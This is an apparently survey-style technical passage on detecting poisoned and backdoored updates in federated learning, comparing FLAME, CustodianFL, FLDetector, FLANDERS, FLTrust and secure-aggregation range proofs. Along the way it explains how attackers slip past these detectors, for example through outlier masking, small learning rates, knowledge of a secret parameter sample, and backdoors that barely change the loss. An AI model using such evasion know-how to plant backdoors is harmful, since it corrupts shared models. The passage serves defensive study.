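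FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh published in 2020, uses cosine similarity to detect updates that are too similar. As Li and Dai explain in *BackdoorIndicator*, the method is based on the assumption that honest clients have distinctive data while attackers share a goal. The server keeps a history of each client's updates, compares the histories in pairs, and gives a low weight to clients whose histories closely resemble another client's. The method therefore needs clients with stable identities, such as hospitals. It can miss a lone attacker, because no accomplice is sending similar updates.

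In *FLAME* (2021), Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues do the opposite and look for models that point in a different direction from the majority. Each round has four steps.

1. The server computes the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, between every two returned models.
2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups models that lie close together. The server requires a cluster to contain at least n/2 + 1 models, so there can be only one, and it removes every model outside it.
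3. The server clips the remaining updates to the median norm of all n updates, including those it removed.
4. It averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that median.

Clustering defences before FLAME split the models into two groups and always removed the smaller one, which excluded honest clients even when nobody was attacking. They could also put honest and poisoned models in the same group when attackers planted several backdoors at once. FLAME treats each poisoned model as a separate outlier, so the number of backdoors does not matter.

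FLAME combines detection with robust aggregation. Some poisoned models lie too close to the majority for clustering to find, so FLAME relies on clipping and noise to counter them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the noise is sufficient for linear models, but rely on experiments for neural networks. In one experiment, on network traffic from internet-connected devices, 40 of 100 clients were malicious. Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a level that cut ordinary accuracy to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough to remove it, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

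The methods make different assumptions about both attackers and honest clients:

| Method | Attackers it can withstand among ten clients | What honest clients must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Up to 3 | IID data and close agreement |
| Median | Up to 4 | Similar values for each parameter |
| Trimmed mean | Up to b, which can be at most 4 | Similar values for each parameter |
| FoolsGold | No fixed limit, but at least 2 who resemble each other | Different from one another |
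| FLAME | Up to 4 | A majority whose models point in similar directions |

### How often FLAME is right

In a test of FLAME with 40 attackers among 100 clients, Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 95.2% and a "true negative rate" of 100%. They define the first as the share of flagged models that were poisoned, which is normally called precision, and the second as the share of accepted models that were honest. These figures imply that FLAME flagged all 40 poisoned models and 2 of the 60 honest ones. By the usual definitions, its true positive rate was 100% and its false positive rate was 3.3%.

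When Nguyen and colleagues distributed the CIFAR-10 photographs very unevenly across clients, making the data strongly non-IID, FLAME no longer detected the poisoned models. The backdoor still never worked, which they attribute to the noise FLAME adds.

Li and Dai measured FLAME's error rates on CIFAR-10. The server picked 10 of 100 clients per round, and one attacker took part in every round for 250 rounds. Honest clients trained with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.05, and the attacker used various rates. A distribution parameter controlled how uneven the data was, with lower values meaning more uneven. Each cell gives the true positive rate (the share of poisoned updates flagged), then the false positive rate (the share of honest updates flagged).

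| Attacker's learning rate | Very uneven (0.2) | Uneven (0.5) | Less uneven (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% / 44.2% | 0% / 44.3% | 0% / 44.3% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% / 44.0% | 0.8% / 44.2% | 0.4% / 44.2% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% / 40.1% | 1.6% / 44.2% | 1.2% / 44.1% |
| 0.055 | 100% / 33.6% | 99.6% / 33.7% | 54.4% / 38.4% |

The minimum cluster size almost entirely explains the false positive rates. With ten clients, a cluster needs six models, and the figures fit a server that kept six and removed four in nearly every round. The false positive rate is 4/9 (44.4%) if all four are honest and 3/9 (33.3%) if one is the attacker. Removing four clients at random would catch the attacker 40% of the time, so FLAME did worse than chance at the two lowest learning rates. An attacker who trains in small steps stays close to the centre of the group, while honest clients with unusual data end up at the edge.

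Such errors help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate on very uneven data, the backdoor worked 66.8% of the time without any defence and 83.0% with FLAME. Li and Dai explain that removing honest updates increases the weight of the poisoned one, here from a tenth to a sixth. Multi-Krum had similar error rates on the same data. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) also warn in *FedIDM* that when many attackers collude, outlier-based methods may discard honest updates and keep poisoned ones.

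The two studies differ on whether noise makes up for missed detections. Nguyen and colleagues found that it did, even on the most uneven data, whereas Li and Dai found working backdoors whenever FLAME missed the attacker. Different amounts of noise could explain the difference. Li and Dai also compared FLAME with their own detector, just as Nguyen and colleagues had compared FLAME with earlier methods.

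FoolsGold's results match its assumptions. With two to six attackers among the ten clients, it flagged at least 99% of poisoned updates, but with a single attacker on CIFAR-10, it flagged between 0% and 77%, depending on the attack. It also down-weighted between 29% and 55% of honest updates, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare.

### CustodianFL

In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Wu and colleagues assume that attacks are infrequent, so a defence should leave ordinary rounds alone. Their method, CustodianFL, runs a cosine check in every round and a stricter distance check only when the cosine check raises suspicion. They presented it at the PRISM workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

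In the cosine check, the server computes the cosine similarity between each client's new model and two references, the last global model and the last model it accepted from that client. If any similarity falls below a threshold γ, the server runs the distance check for the whole round. The cosine check does not itself exclude any client. The first round has no references, so the server runs the distance check automatically.

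The distance check then has three steps.

1. For each client i, the server computes ℓᵢ, the L2 distance between the client's model and the last global model.
2. It computes the mean μ of the n distances and their sample standard deviation s = √(Σ(ℓᵢ − μ)² / (n − 1)).
3. It removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λs, where the operator chooses λ.

The method does not flag unusually small distances. The distance from the last global model is the L2 norm of the update, so the test is a limit on update size that the server recalculates each round. To counter attackers who know the method, Han and colleagues offer a variant that replaces both references with a Multi-Krum average of the current round's models, so that the distance does measure disagreement with other clients.

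The cosine check compares whole models, not updates, so it detects only large changes. If the reference model has a norm of 100, adding an update of norm 10 at a right angle to it gives a similarity of 0.995. An update in the same direction would need a norm of about 173 to lower the similarity to 0.5. For a model of all zeros, which is one of the attacks in the paper, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the code needs a rule for that case.

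Han and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 with four malicious clients among ten. With γ at 0.5, the cosine check succeeded in at least 93% of rounds against both random model weights and model replacement. An earlier version of the paper, by Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023), defines success as correctly deciding whether a round contains an attack, so the 93% figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

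### How outliers hide one another

The distance check adapts the three-sigma rule, under which 99.7% of values in a normal distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean. With λ = 3, the check should flag only about one honest client in 740. But including the outlier in the calculation raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which statisticians call masking.

In the ten-hospital example, the distances are the updates without their signs. The mean is 20.2 and the standard deviation is 62.5, so the limit is 20.2 + 3 × 62.5 = 207.6, and the update of 198 passes. A larger update would pass too. Suppose k of n clients are at distance M and the rest are at 0. The mean is kM/n, and the sample standard deviation is M√(k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))). The number of standard deviations between an outlier and the mean is then

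(M − kM/n) / s = √((n − 1)(n − k) / (nk)).

M cancels out, so the size of the attack makes no difference. Any spread among the honest distances lowers the result. For one outlier among ten clients, the formula gives 9/√10 ≈ 2.85, so a three-sigma rule can never flag it. The rule needs at least eleven clients to flag a single outlier.

Several attackers make each other even harder to detect. Among ten clients, two identical outliers can be at most 1.90 standard deviations from the mean, three at most 1.45 and four at most 1.16. Adding clients hardly helps if the share of attackers stays the same. With 40% attackers, the maximum approaches only 1.22 as the group grows.

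This helps explain why 0.5 worked best when Han and colleagues tested λ from 0.5 to 3, again with four malicious clients among ten. At 1.5 or above, the check cannot flag four identical extreme outliers. A value of 1 would catch them, but 0.5 leaves some margin for catching attackers whose distances differ. When the attackers submitted random weights, the check at 0.5 flagged all 400 malicious submissions in 100 rounds and none of the honest ones. That is plausible, because four very large distances raise the mean far above every honest client's distance.

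The low setting is a problem when the distance check runs and there is no extreme outlier. In a normal distribution, 31% of values lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean. Suppose the tenth hospital is honest and sends +0.5. The limit is then 0.64, and the server removes the three hospitals that sent −0.7, +0.8 and +1.0. Something similar probably happens in the first round of training, when the distance check always runs, and after any false alarm from the cosine check.

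Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of flagging an honest client, e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π)). The bound is 0.15% for λ = 3 but 70% for λ = 0.5, the setting they recommend, so it guarantees little there. They also argue that, by the central limit theorem, models tend towards a normal distribution, especially with 30 or more clients. But that theorem describes averages of many independent values, and adding clients does not change the distribution of individual clients' distances.

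### Using medians to set the limit

Using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids most masking. To compute the MAD, the server finds the median of the distances, measures how far each distance is from it, and takes the median of those differences. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation, so the server can set the limit at the median plus three scaled MADs.

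With one attacker at 198, the median distance is 0.5 and the MAD is 0.25. The limit is 0.5 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.25 = 1.61, which is below 198 and above every honest hospital's distance. The table compares the rules in this round, in the all-honest round, and in a round where the hospitals that had sent +0.6, +0.8 and +1.0 join the attacker in sending 198.

| Round | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | Median + 3 scaled MADs |
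|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest hospitals | Limit 1.37, flags nobody | Limit 0.64, flags three honest hospitals | Limit 1.34, flags nobody |
| One attacker | Limit 207.6, flags nobody | Limit 51.5, flags the attacker | Limit 1.61, flags the attacker |
| Four attackers | Limit 385.6, flags nobody | Limit 130.4, flags all four | Limit 2.55, flags all four |

Only the median rule gives the right result in all three rounds. It fails once attackers make up half of the group. If five of the ten hospitals are at a distance of 198, the median and the MAD both rise to about 99 and the limit exceeds 500, so the rule flags none of them. An MAD computed from only ten distances is a rough estimate, so the real false positive rate will be higher than for a normal distribution with a known spread.

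The rule doesn't help the hospital with the rare disease either. The hospital's honest update of +12 is far above the limit of 1.61, and because masking no longer inflates the limit, the rule excludes this update more reliably than the three-sigma rule would. Han and colleagues do not test a median-based limit, so its performance on their tasks is unknown.

### CustodianFL's test results

Han and colleagues compared CustodianFL with five other defences, including Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and the trimmed mean, with ten clients, one of them malicious. They report that its test accuracy came closest to that of training without an attack, but they show the results as curves and give no figures for the remaining loss of accuracy. In the earlier version, the defence also contained a random-weights attack in a trial on 20 ordinary computers, five of them malicious, but the trial used a very simple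 digit classifier and lasted ten rounds.

The evidence is weaker for the two attacks that the paper classes as backdoors, label flipping and model replacement. Han and colleagues judge both by ordinary test accuracy, which reveals little about a backdoor. They also changed λ to 2 for these tests and called the limit "tighter", although a higher λ makes it looser. A λ of 2 can catch one extreme outlier among ten, which reaches 2.85 standard deviations, but not two identical ones, which reach 1.90. An operator would have to choose between a λ of 0.5 and 2 without knowing which attack was coming or how many clients would take part.

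### Proving that the server ran the checks

A hospital whose update the server has removed may wonder whether the server followed its own rules. In CustodianFL, the server provides a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that lets each client verify that the server carried out the calculation correctly without seeing the other clients' models.

Producing the proof takes far longer than verifying it. On a cloud machine with 16 processor cores, producing the proof took 33 seconds for a small image network, 96 seconds for a text model and 100 seconds for a larger image network. These times cover both checks. Verification took 3 milliseconds in every case, and the proof is 128 bytes long.

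The times are this short because the server runs both checks on only the second-to-last layer of each model. In the small image network, that layer has 7,936 of the 1,199,882 parameters, or 0.7%. The variant meant to counter attackers who know the method uses all the parameters, about 151 times as many, and the published times do not cover it. If proof time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one round would take about 83 minutes. That might suit hospitals that train overnight, but Han and colleagues name proof time as an obstacle to wider use.

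The proof shows only that the server applied the rule as written, so it would also verify for a round in which the rule removed three honest hospitals.

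## Comparing an update with the client's past and with trusted data

The honest update of +12 from the hospital with the rare disease fails both a size limit and any comparison with other hospitals. When honest clients vary this much, the server needs something else to compare an update with, such as the client's own earlier updates, which show what is normal for that client, or data that the server's operators have collected and checked themselves.

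### Predicting a client's next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues base their detector, *FLDetector* (2022), on the first of these. An honest client's data stay roughly the same from round to round, so its update should change mainly because the global model has changed. The server can estimate that effect and predict the next update:

predicted Δᵢ,ₜ = Δᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Hₜ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

Here Δᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is client i's previous update, wₜ − wₜ₋₁ is the change in the global model since then, and the matrix Hₜ describes how updates respond to such a change. Apart from its sign, Hₜ approximates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The server estimates a single Hₜ for all clients from how the global model and the combined update changed in earlier rounds.

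In the length-of-stay model, each hospital moves the parameter halfway towards its local average, so H is −0.5. If the global model rises from 6 to 6.4, each hospital's predicted update is its previous update minus 0.2.

| Client | Update at 6 | Predicted at 6.4 | Sent at 6.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with 4-day stays | −1 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Hospital with the rare disease | +12 | +11.8 | +11.8 | 0 |
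| Hospital with 4-day stays whose records switch from days to hours | −1 | −1.2 | +44.8 | 46 |
| Hospital whose records were always in hours | +45 | +44.8 | +44.8 | 0 |
| Attacker who imitates a hospital with 30-day stays | +12 | +11.8 | +11.8 | 0 |

The hospital with the rare disease passes this check, although it would fail any comparison with its peers. The check also catches the hospital whose records suddenly switch to hours. However, it misses a fault that was there from the beginning and an attacker who behaves consistently, because it looks only for changes in behaviour.

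FLDetector turns the prediction errors into a decision as follows.

1. The server computes the L2 distance between each client's predicted and actual updates.
2. It divides each distance by the sum of all clients' distances, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. It averages each client's share over the last ten rounds, which gives a suspicion score.
4. It applies the gap statistic, a test that compares how tightly the scores cluster with how tightly random scores would. If one cluster describes the scores best, the server flags nobody.
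5. If there seem to be several clusters, the server splits the clients into two groups and flags the group with the higher average score.

Zhang and colleagues then have the server stop training, remove the flagged clients and start again.

Averaging over ten rounds smooths out chance errors but delays detection. Suppose ten clients each have a share of 0.1 until one turns hostile and its share jumps to 0.9. After that round, its score is (9 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 10 = 0.18, compared with about 0.09 for the others. Its score reaches 0.9 only after ten hostile rounds.

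### How well FLDetector works

Zhang and colleagues report accurate detection against several attacks on three datasets. All clients took part in every round, and detection began only at round 50, so the server had a full history for every client.

Later tests have been much less favourable. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) finds FLDetector inaccurate in many cases and attributes this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients, especially when attackers combine backdoors with attempts to degrade the model's overall performance.

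*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) reports the worst figures for FLDetector. The tests used 100 clients with uneven data, 20 of them malicious in each round. FLDetector's true positive rate and precision were both between 18% and 22% for every attack and dataset. Discarding 20 clients at random would have done equally well, with a false positive rate of 20%, which is about what FLDetector's figures imply.

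Gabrielli and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the same H has to suit every honest client. If one hospital's software moves the parameter nine tenths of the way to the local average, an H of −0.5 will predict its updates wrongly in every round, even though the hospital has done nothing unusual. The other is their attack setup. They picked a new random set of malicious clients each round, so a client could alternate between honest and hostile behaviour, but FLDetector's ten-round average works best when the same clients stay hostile.

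The test was also hard on FLDetector because the whole run lasted 50 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues only began detection at round 50. All three papers were also promoting their own methods. Still, they all report that FLDetector struggles with varied data, which is where clients' histories would be most useful to a server.

### Forecasting every client's model at once

The method that Gabrielli and colleagues propose instead is called FLANDERS. The server places the returned models side by side in a matrix Θₜ, with one column per client and one row per parameter. It treats the sequence of matrices as a time series and forecasts the next one with a matrix autoregressive model:

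Θₜ = A Θₜ₋₁ B + noise

The matrix A describes how each parameter depends on the previous values of all parameters, and the matrix B describes how each client's model depends on all clients' previous models. In each round, the server fits A and B to the last few rounds and forecasts the current models. A client's score is the squared L2 distance between the model it sent and the forecast. The server keeps the k clients with the lowest scores and passes their models to any aggregation rule.

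The server replaces a flagged model in the history with the client's earlier model or the current global model. Otherwise, the next forecast would resemble the flagged model, and a second poisoned model would look normal. However, the server could keep flagging an honest hospital whose patients have permanently changed, because the hospital's new models never enter the history and the server may keep comparing them with its old ones.

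Fitting A for a whole neural network would take too much computation, so the server uses a sample of 500 parameters. With 100 clients, A then has 250,000 entries and B has 10,000. In the experiments, the server fitted them to the last two rounds, which contain at most 100,000 values. Many different pairs of A and B would therefore fit those rounds perfectly. Because a good fit to the past means little here, the evidence that FLANDERS works has to come from its test results.

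In the test with 20 malicious clients out of 100, FLANDERS discarded every poisoned model and no honest ones on all four image datasets for three of the four attacks. Adding it to plain averaging raised accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits under a random-noise attack from 18% to 86%. The fourth attack searches for poisoned models that push the average as far as possible from where honest training would take it. Against this attack, FLANDERS found all the poisoned models on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 58% on CIFAR-10, but only 13% on the two simplest datasets, which is worse than chance.

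With 80 malicious clients, FLANDERS made no errors on any dataset. This is the clearest advantage of using history, because comparisons between clients cannot work when most are hostile. The resulting global models were still poor, even though the filter had removed every poisoned client model. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was about 33% with plain averaging and 43% with the best robust rule.

The later journal version, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, shows that the gap between the scores of honest and poisoned models can be small. With ten clients and MNIST, honest models averaged 1.20 and poisoned ones 211 when attackers sent random noise. When attackers instead searched for the most damaging models, honest models averaged 0.54 and poisoned ones 0.64. On CIFAR-100, the averages for that attack were 1.18 and 1.19.

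Precision also equals the true positive rate in every reported cell, so the server discarded exactly as many models as there were poisoned ones. A real server would not know how many were poisoned. If it always kept 80 of 100 clients, it would discard 20 honest ones in every clean round. Gabrielli and colleagues mention a fixed score threshold as an alternative, but the detection figures do not measure how well one would work.

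The sample of 500 parameters has to stay secret. In a test with 20 clients, the attackers knew the sample and used the server's forecasting method to send models close to its forecasts. FLANDERS then selected their models over honest ones, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging fell to 10%, compared with 25% without a filter. Attackers who guessed the wrong parameters did far less damage. Sampling is also riskier with backdoors, and there is no claim yet that FLANDERS detects them. If an attack changes one parameter in a thousand, a random sample of 500 misses all the changed ones about 61% of the time.

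### Clients without a usable history

Neither method can make a prediction for a hospital that has just joined. FLANDERS instead scores the newcomer by the distance between its model and the current global model, which is the size of its update. The server ranks this score against the forecast errors of established clients, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose nine hospitals have forecast errors of about 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, and a tenth joins with an ordinary update of +0.5. Its score is 0.5 squared, or 0.25, the highest of the ten, so a server that keeps nine clients discards it. FLANDERS as tested also looks back only one round, so a hospital that misses one round because of a power cut counts as new.

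A more lenient threshold for newcomers would fix this, but attackers could exploit it where registration is open, because a client with a bad record can come back under a new identity. This is harder for hospitals that join by contract.

In large phone networks, the server has almost no history for each phone. Suppose it picks 1,000 of a million phones in each round, so each phone takes part about once in a thousand rounds. On average, only one of the 1,000 phones will also have been in the previous round, and FLANDERS has to score the other 999 by the size of their updates. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method then becomes similar to Krum. It seems closer to a size check, because Krum measures distances between clients. FLDetector would need about 10,000 rounds to collect ten updates from one phone, which is as long as the longest training runs that *Advances and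 Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes. By then the global model would have changed too much for a prediction that assumes small changes. In many such systems, the server couldn't link updates to a phone's history anyway, because it keeps no identifiers for the phones.

A client that is hostile from the start causes a different problem, because its history is complete but false. Gabrielli and colleagues describe a client that sends poisoned models in the first two rounds. The second model resembles the first, so its score may be low. They recommend a robust rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean for the first round, when there is no forecast yet. This protects the global model, but in their worked example the first poisoned model still enters the matrix the server uses for its next forecast.

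Their experiments leave some doubt about this case. The attack starts in round 1 according to the description of the set-up, but in round 3 according to the caption of a graph showing 80% malicious clients on MNIST. A start in round 3 would have given the server two clean rounds to learn from. The malicious clients were also redrawn at random, so few of them were malicious in every round when their share was 20%.

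Checking updates against a client's history therefore works best in a stable group of organisations that started out honest. It conflicts with the third premise, that the attacker does not control the data the defender learns from, because each client's history consists of updates it sent itself. CustodianFL's comparison with a client's last accepted model has the same weakness.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

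Data that the operators collected themselves are harder for an attacker to influence, and they are available from the first round. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong published in 2020, uses a small clean dataset on the server. In each round the server trains the global model on this dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update Δ₀. It then gives every client a trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

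An update at a right angle to the server's, or pointing the opposite way, therefore scores 0. The server also rescales every update to the length of Δ₀, so that a large update gains nothing from its size, and takes the average weighted by trust:

change in the global model = Σ TSᵢ × (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) Δᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

FLTrust needs no client history and no honest majority, but it does need the server's update, Δ₀, to point in a good direction. The length-of-stay model has only one parameter, so every update points either up or down, and the formula returns the server's own update whenever at least one client agrees with its direction. Suppose the trusted patients stay 5 days on average and the global model is at 6. The server's update is then −0.5. The six honest hospitals with positive updates get a trust score of 0, and the model falls to 5.5, even though the average honest update is positive.

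In a larger model, clients can contribute information missing from the server's data, but FLTrust cannot judge those contributions. Suppose one parameter predicts how long ordinary patients stay, and another predicts how long patients with the rare disease stay. The server has data only on ordinary patients, so its update is (0.3, 0).

| Client | Update | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
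| Hospital with rare patients only | (0, 12) | 0 | Excluded |
| Hospital with both kinds | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.18, 0.24) |
| Attacker | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.6 | (0.18, −0.24) |

The server ignores the hospital that knows most about the disease. It trusts the attacker as much as the honest hospital with both kinds of patients, because its own data contain nothing about the second parameter. A small dataset can be good enough if it covers all the important groups, but the operators must know what those groups are to collect one.

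In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, the server generates a dataset during training instead of collecting data. If the server derives such a dataset from the global model, attackers who have already influenced the model may also influence the dataset.

### Reference and auditor models

A server can also use trusted data to examine how a client's model processes its inputs. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with two additional models. The reference model has the same architecture as the global model, and the server trains it on part of a public dataset. The auditor is a one-class classifier, which learns what normal examples look like without seeing abnormal ones.

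1. The server runs the reference model on the public data. For each example, it records the input, the activations (the numbers that the last hidden layer produces) and the output probability.
2. It trains the auditor on the records from the training part of the public data.
3. It loads each client's parameters into the reference model, runs the model on the test part, and records the same quantities.
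4. The auditor marks each record as normal or abnormal. The percentage of abnormal ones is the client's poisoned rate, hᵢ.
5. The server accepts the update if hᵢ is at most h_test + α × |h_test − h_train|.

Here h_train and h_test are the percentages that the auditor marks as abnormal for the reference model on the two parts of the public data. Raza and colleagues set α to 1. If the two rates are 5% and 8%, the limit is 8 + 3 = 11%. But if both are 5%, the limit is also 5%, which leaves no margin. An honest client whose true rate equals the reference model's would then exceed the limit by chance nearly half of the time. Oddly, an auditor that performs equally well on old and new data produces the strictest limit.

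The server never compares clients with each other, so the amount of work grows only in proportion to the number of clients. Raza and colleagues tested the method on heart recordings and activity recognition, and report better detection than earlier methods. They also assume that attackers may know the whole procedure, including the results for their own updates.

In return, they assume a public dataset that covers every class and that attackers cannot poison. They concede that this assumption may look very strong, but note that such datasets are common in fields like health. The method also relies on independently trained models having similar activations. Two networks can compute the same outputs with the units of a layer in a different order, and the auditor would then see the activations in a different order too. The reference and client models therefore probably need the same starting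 parameters. In early rounds, when the global model has learned little, honest models may also look abnormal beside a fully trained reference.

An earlier paper, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), applied anomaly detection directly to the updates with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on honest updates should reconstruct poisoned ones badly. Raza and colleagues object that this training takes many updates known to be honest, which are hard to get.

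### Scoring an update by its effect on the model

The most direct way to use trusted data is to apply each update separately and check whether the model improves on that data. The score is the loss (the model's average error) before the update minus the loss after it, so a positive score means an improvement. Suppose the trusted patients stay 6.4 days on average and the global model predicts 6. If the loss is the squared difference, it starts at 0.16. An update of +0.3 lowers it to 0.01 and scores +0.15. The update from the hospital with the rare disease raises the loss to about 135, so that hospital again looks like an attacker.

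Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, measured how much poisoning such a test can reveal. Three clients trained a network intrusion detector, and one reversed some of its labels. The server then tested each client's model on shared data.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy of the attacker's own model |
|---|---|
| None | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 84.33% |

Muallem and colleagues conclude that a server could flag an attacker that reverses at least 40% of its labels. At 20%, accuracy falls by only 0.14 percentage points, while the three honest models differed by 0.07 points on their own test data. The evidence comes from only one simulation, in which the server pooled models built from decision trees instead of averaging them. The last figure is also puzzling, because a two-class model that learns from mostly reversed labels should usually be wrong.

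Loss-based scoring suits openly distributed training of language models, where updates come from strangers with no track record. Gauntlet, which the Templar project uses, compares the loss before and after each contribution. Trusted text is easy to obtain, so the main drawback is the computation needed to run the model again for every contribution the server scores.

This kind of score is good at finding useless or openly harmful contributions, but a backdoor hardly affects it. Suppose an attacker trains honestly, which lowers the loss by 0.001, and adds a backdoor that raises the loss by 10 on texts with a certain phrase. If one text in 100,000 contains the phrase, the backdoor raises the average loss by only 0.0001, and the contribution still scores +0.0009. A random test batch of 1,000 texts would contain no such text 99% of the time, in which case the backdoor would not affect the score.

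## Checking updates the server is not allowed to see

Every check so far, except the limits that clients apply to themselves, requires the server to read each client's update. Many federated systems prevent this because an update can reveal the data that produced it. In the length-of-stay model, an update covers half the distance to the local average, so a server that receives an update of −1 can double it and infer that the hospital's patients stay 4 days on average, two fewer than the predicted 6. If the hospital trained on a single patient, that is how long the patient stayed. Extracting data from a large network's update is harder, but *RoFL* cites several studies that reconstructed sensitive training data from updates.

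### How masks hide an update

The standard secure aggregation protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, reveals only the sum of the updates. To do this, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose three clients have updates of 4, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12.

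| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +613 (with B), +250 (with C) | 867 |
| B | 7 | −613 (with A), +871 (with C) | 265 |
| C | 9 | −250 (with A), −871 (with B) | 888 |

The three numbers add up to 2,020, which wraps to 20, the sum of the updates. Because each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, A's 867 could hide any update. The masks also hide an attacker's update. If C replaces its 9 with 198, it sends 77 instead of 888, which looks no more suspicious, and the total becomes 209.

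If a client drops out, the masks it shares with the others no longer cancel. Without C, the server would get 867 + 265, which wraps to 132 instead of 11. Clients therefore give one another pieces of the secrets that generate their masks, so that the remaining clients can help the server rebuild a missing client's masks. A dishonest server could receive C's number, claim that C had dropped out, and use the rebuilt masks to uncover C's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask. The other clients help the server remove either a client's private mask or its shared masks, but never both.

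The sum still reveals something. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) write in *ACORN* that an acceptable level of accuracy and privacy takes at least 100 to 10,000 clients per sum, depending on the application. Ten hospitals are far fewer, and if nine of them shared their updates with the server, it could subtract those from the sum to get the tenth. A dishonest server can also send chosen clients a model built to make their data easier to extract. To detect this, Bell and colleagues suggest that, before continuing, clients compare hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received.

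### Which detectors stop working

A server that sees only the total, 209, cannot run Krum, the median, FoolsGold or FLAME, because they compare clients' individual updates. FLDetector and FLANDERS also need each client's earlier updates. FLTrust and loss-based scoring don't compare clients, but they still need each update separately. The server may detect that 209 is unusually large, but it cannot identify which client to exclude.

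General-purpose cryptography can in principle run any of these detectors on hidden updates, but according to *RoFL*, the overhead is prohibitive. If a check depends only on one client's update and numbers that everybody knows, the client can run it and prove to the server that the update passed, which adds much less overhead. A limit on the update's norm is one such check.

The server still has to choose the limit without seeing the updates. *RoFL* proposes that clients report their norms and the server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median report. The paper argues that a norm reveals little private information, and that the median is robust enough that clients don't need to prove their reports. Honest updates usually shrink as training converges, and the limit shrinks with them. On handwritten digits, the limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86. It blocked a backdoor that made the model classify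 common 7s as 1s, and it did not slow training.

### Proving that a hidden number is small

A range proof convinces the server that a hidden number lies between two limits. It has three steps.

1. The client commits to the number. It publishes a value that hides the number but that fits no other number the client could feasibly find.
2. The client produces a proof that the committed number lies in the range.
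3. The server checks the proof against the commitment and learns only whether it is valid.

A common form of commitment to a number w is

c = g^w h^r,

where g and h are public and r is random. The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out the exponents from the result. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers:

(g^w₁ h^r₁) × (g^w₂ h^r₂) = g^(w₁ + w₂) h^(r₁ + r₂)

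RoFL uses this property for secure aggregation. The masks serve as the random exponents, and the server learns their sum but not each one. It multiplies all the commitments together, removes the masks' total, and is left with g raised to the sum of the updates. The server can find this sum by search because it is a fairly small whole number, though finding an exponent is infeasible in general.

For the proof, Bell and colleagues use a fact about square numbers. Suppose a client wants to show that a whole number x lies between 0 and 15. It computes

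4x(15 − x) + 1,

which is positive if x is in the range and negative if it is not. Any positive number of this form is the sum of three squares, and no negative number is. If x is 5, the result is 201, which is 14² + 2² + 1². If x is 17, the result is −135, and no three squares will do. The client commits to x and to 14, 2 and 1, and proves that the equation holds between the committed numbers. To do that, it answers a random challenge with a combination of its secrets that comes out right only if the equation holds, except with negligible probability. In practice the client computes the challenge by hashing its own commitments, so it can send everything in one message.

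Wrapping arithmetic makes the L2 norm harder to check, because the norm requires adding up squares. If numbers wrap at 1,000, an entry of 100 has a square of 10,000, which wraps to 0, so a huge update could appear to have a norm of 0. The client must therefore also show that no wrapping occurred. In RoFL, it does this by proving that every entry is small.

The proof must also cover the masks. In the three-client example, C could prove that its update is 9 and then subtract 682 instead of 871 when it applies the mask it shares with B. It would again send 77, and the total would be 209. RoFL and ACORN both check that the masks actually used add up to the total the server removes.

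### What the proofs cost

In RoFL, the client makes a separate commitment for every parameter. For an L2 limit on 262,000 parameters, the client's computation takes 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 on a weak one. The client sends 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. The server needs about 20 seconds per client, or five and a half hours of computing per round for 1,000 clients, although it can spread the work over many machines. It can also begin the next round while it verifies the last one, but must go back a round if a proof fails.

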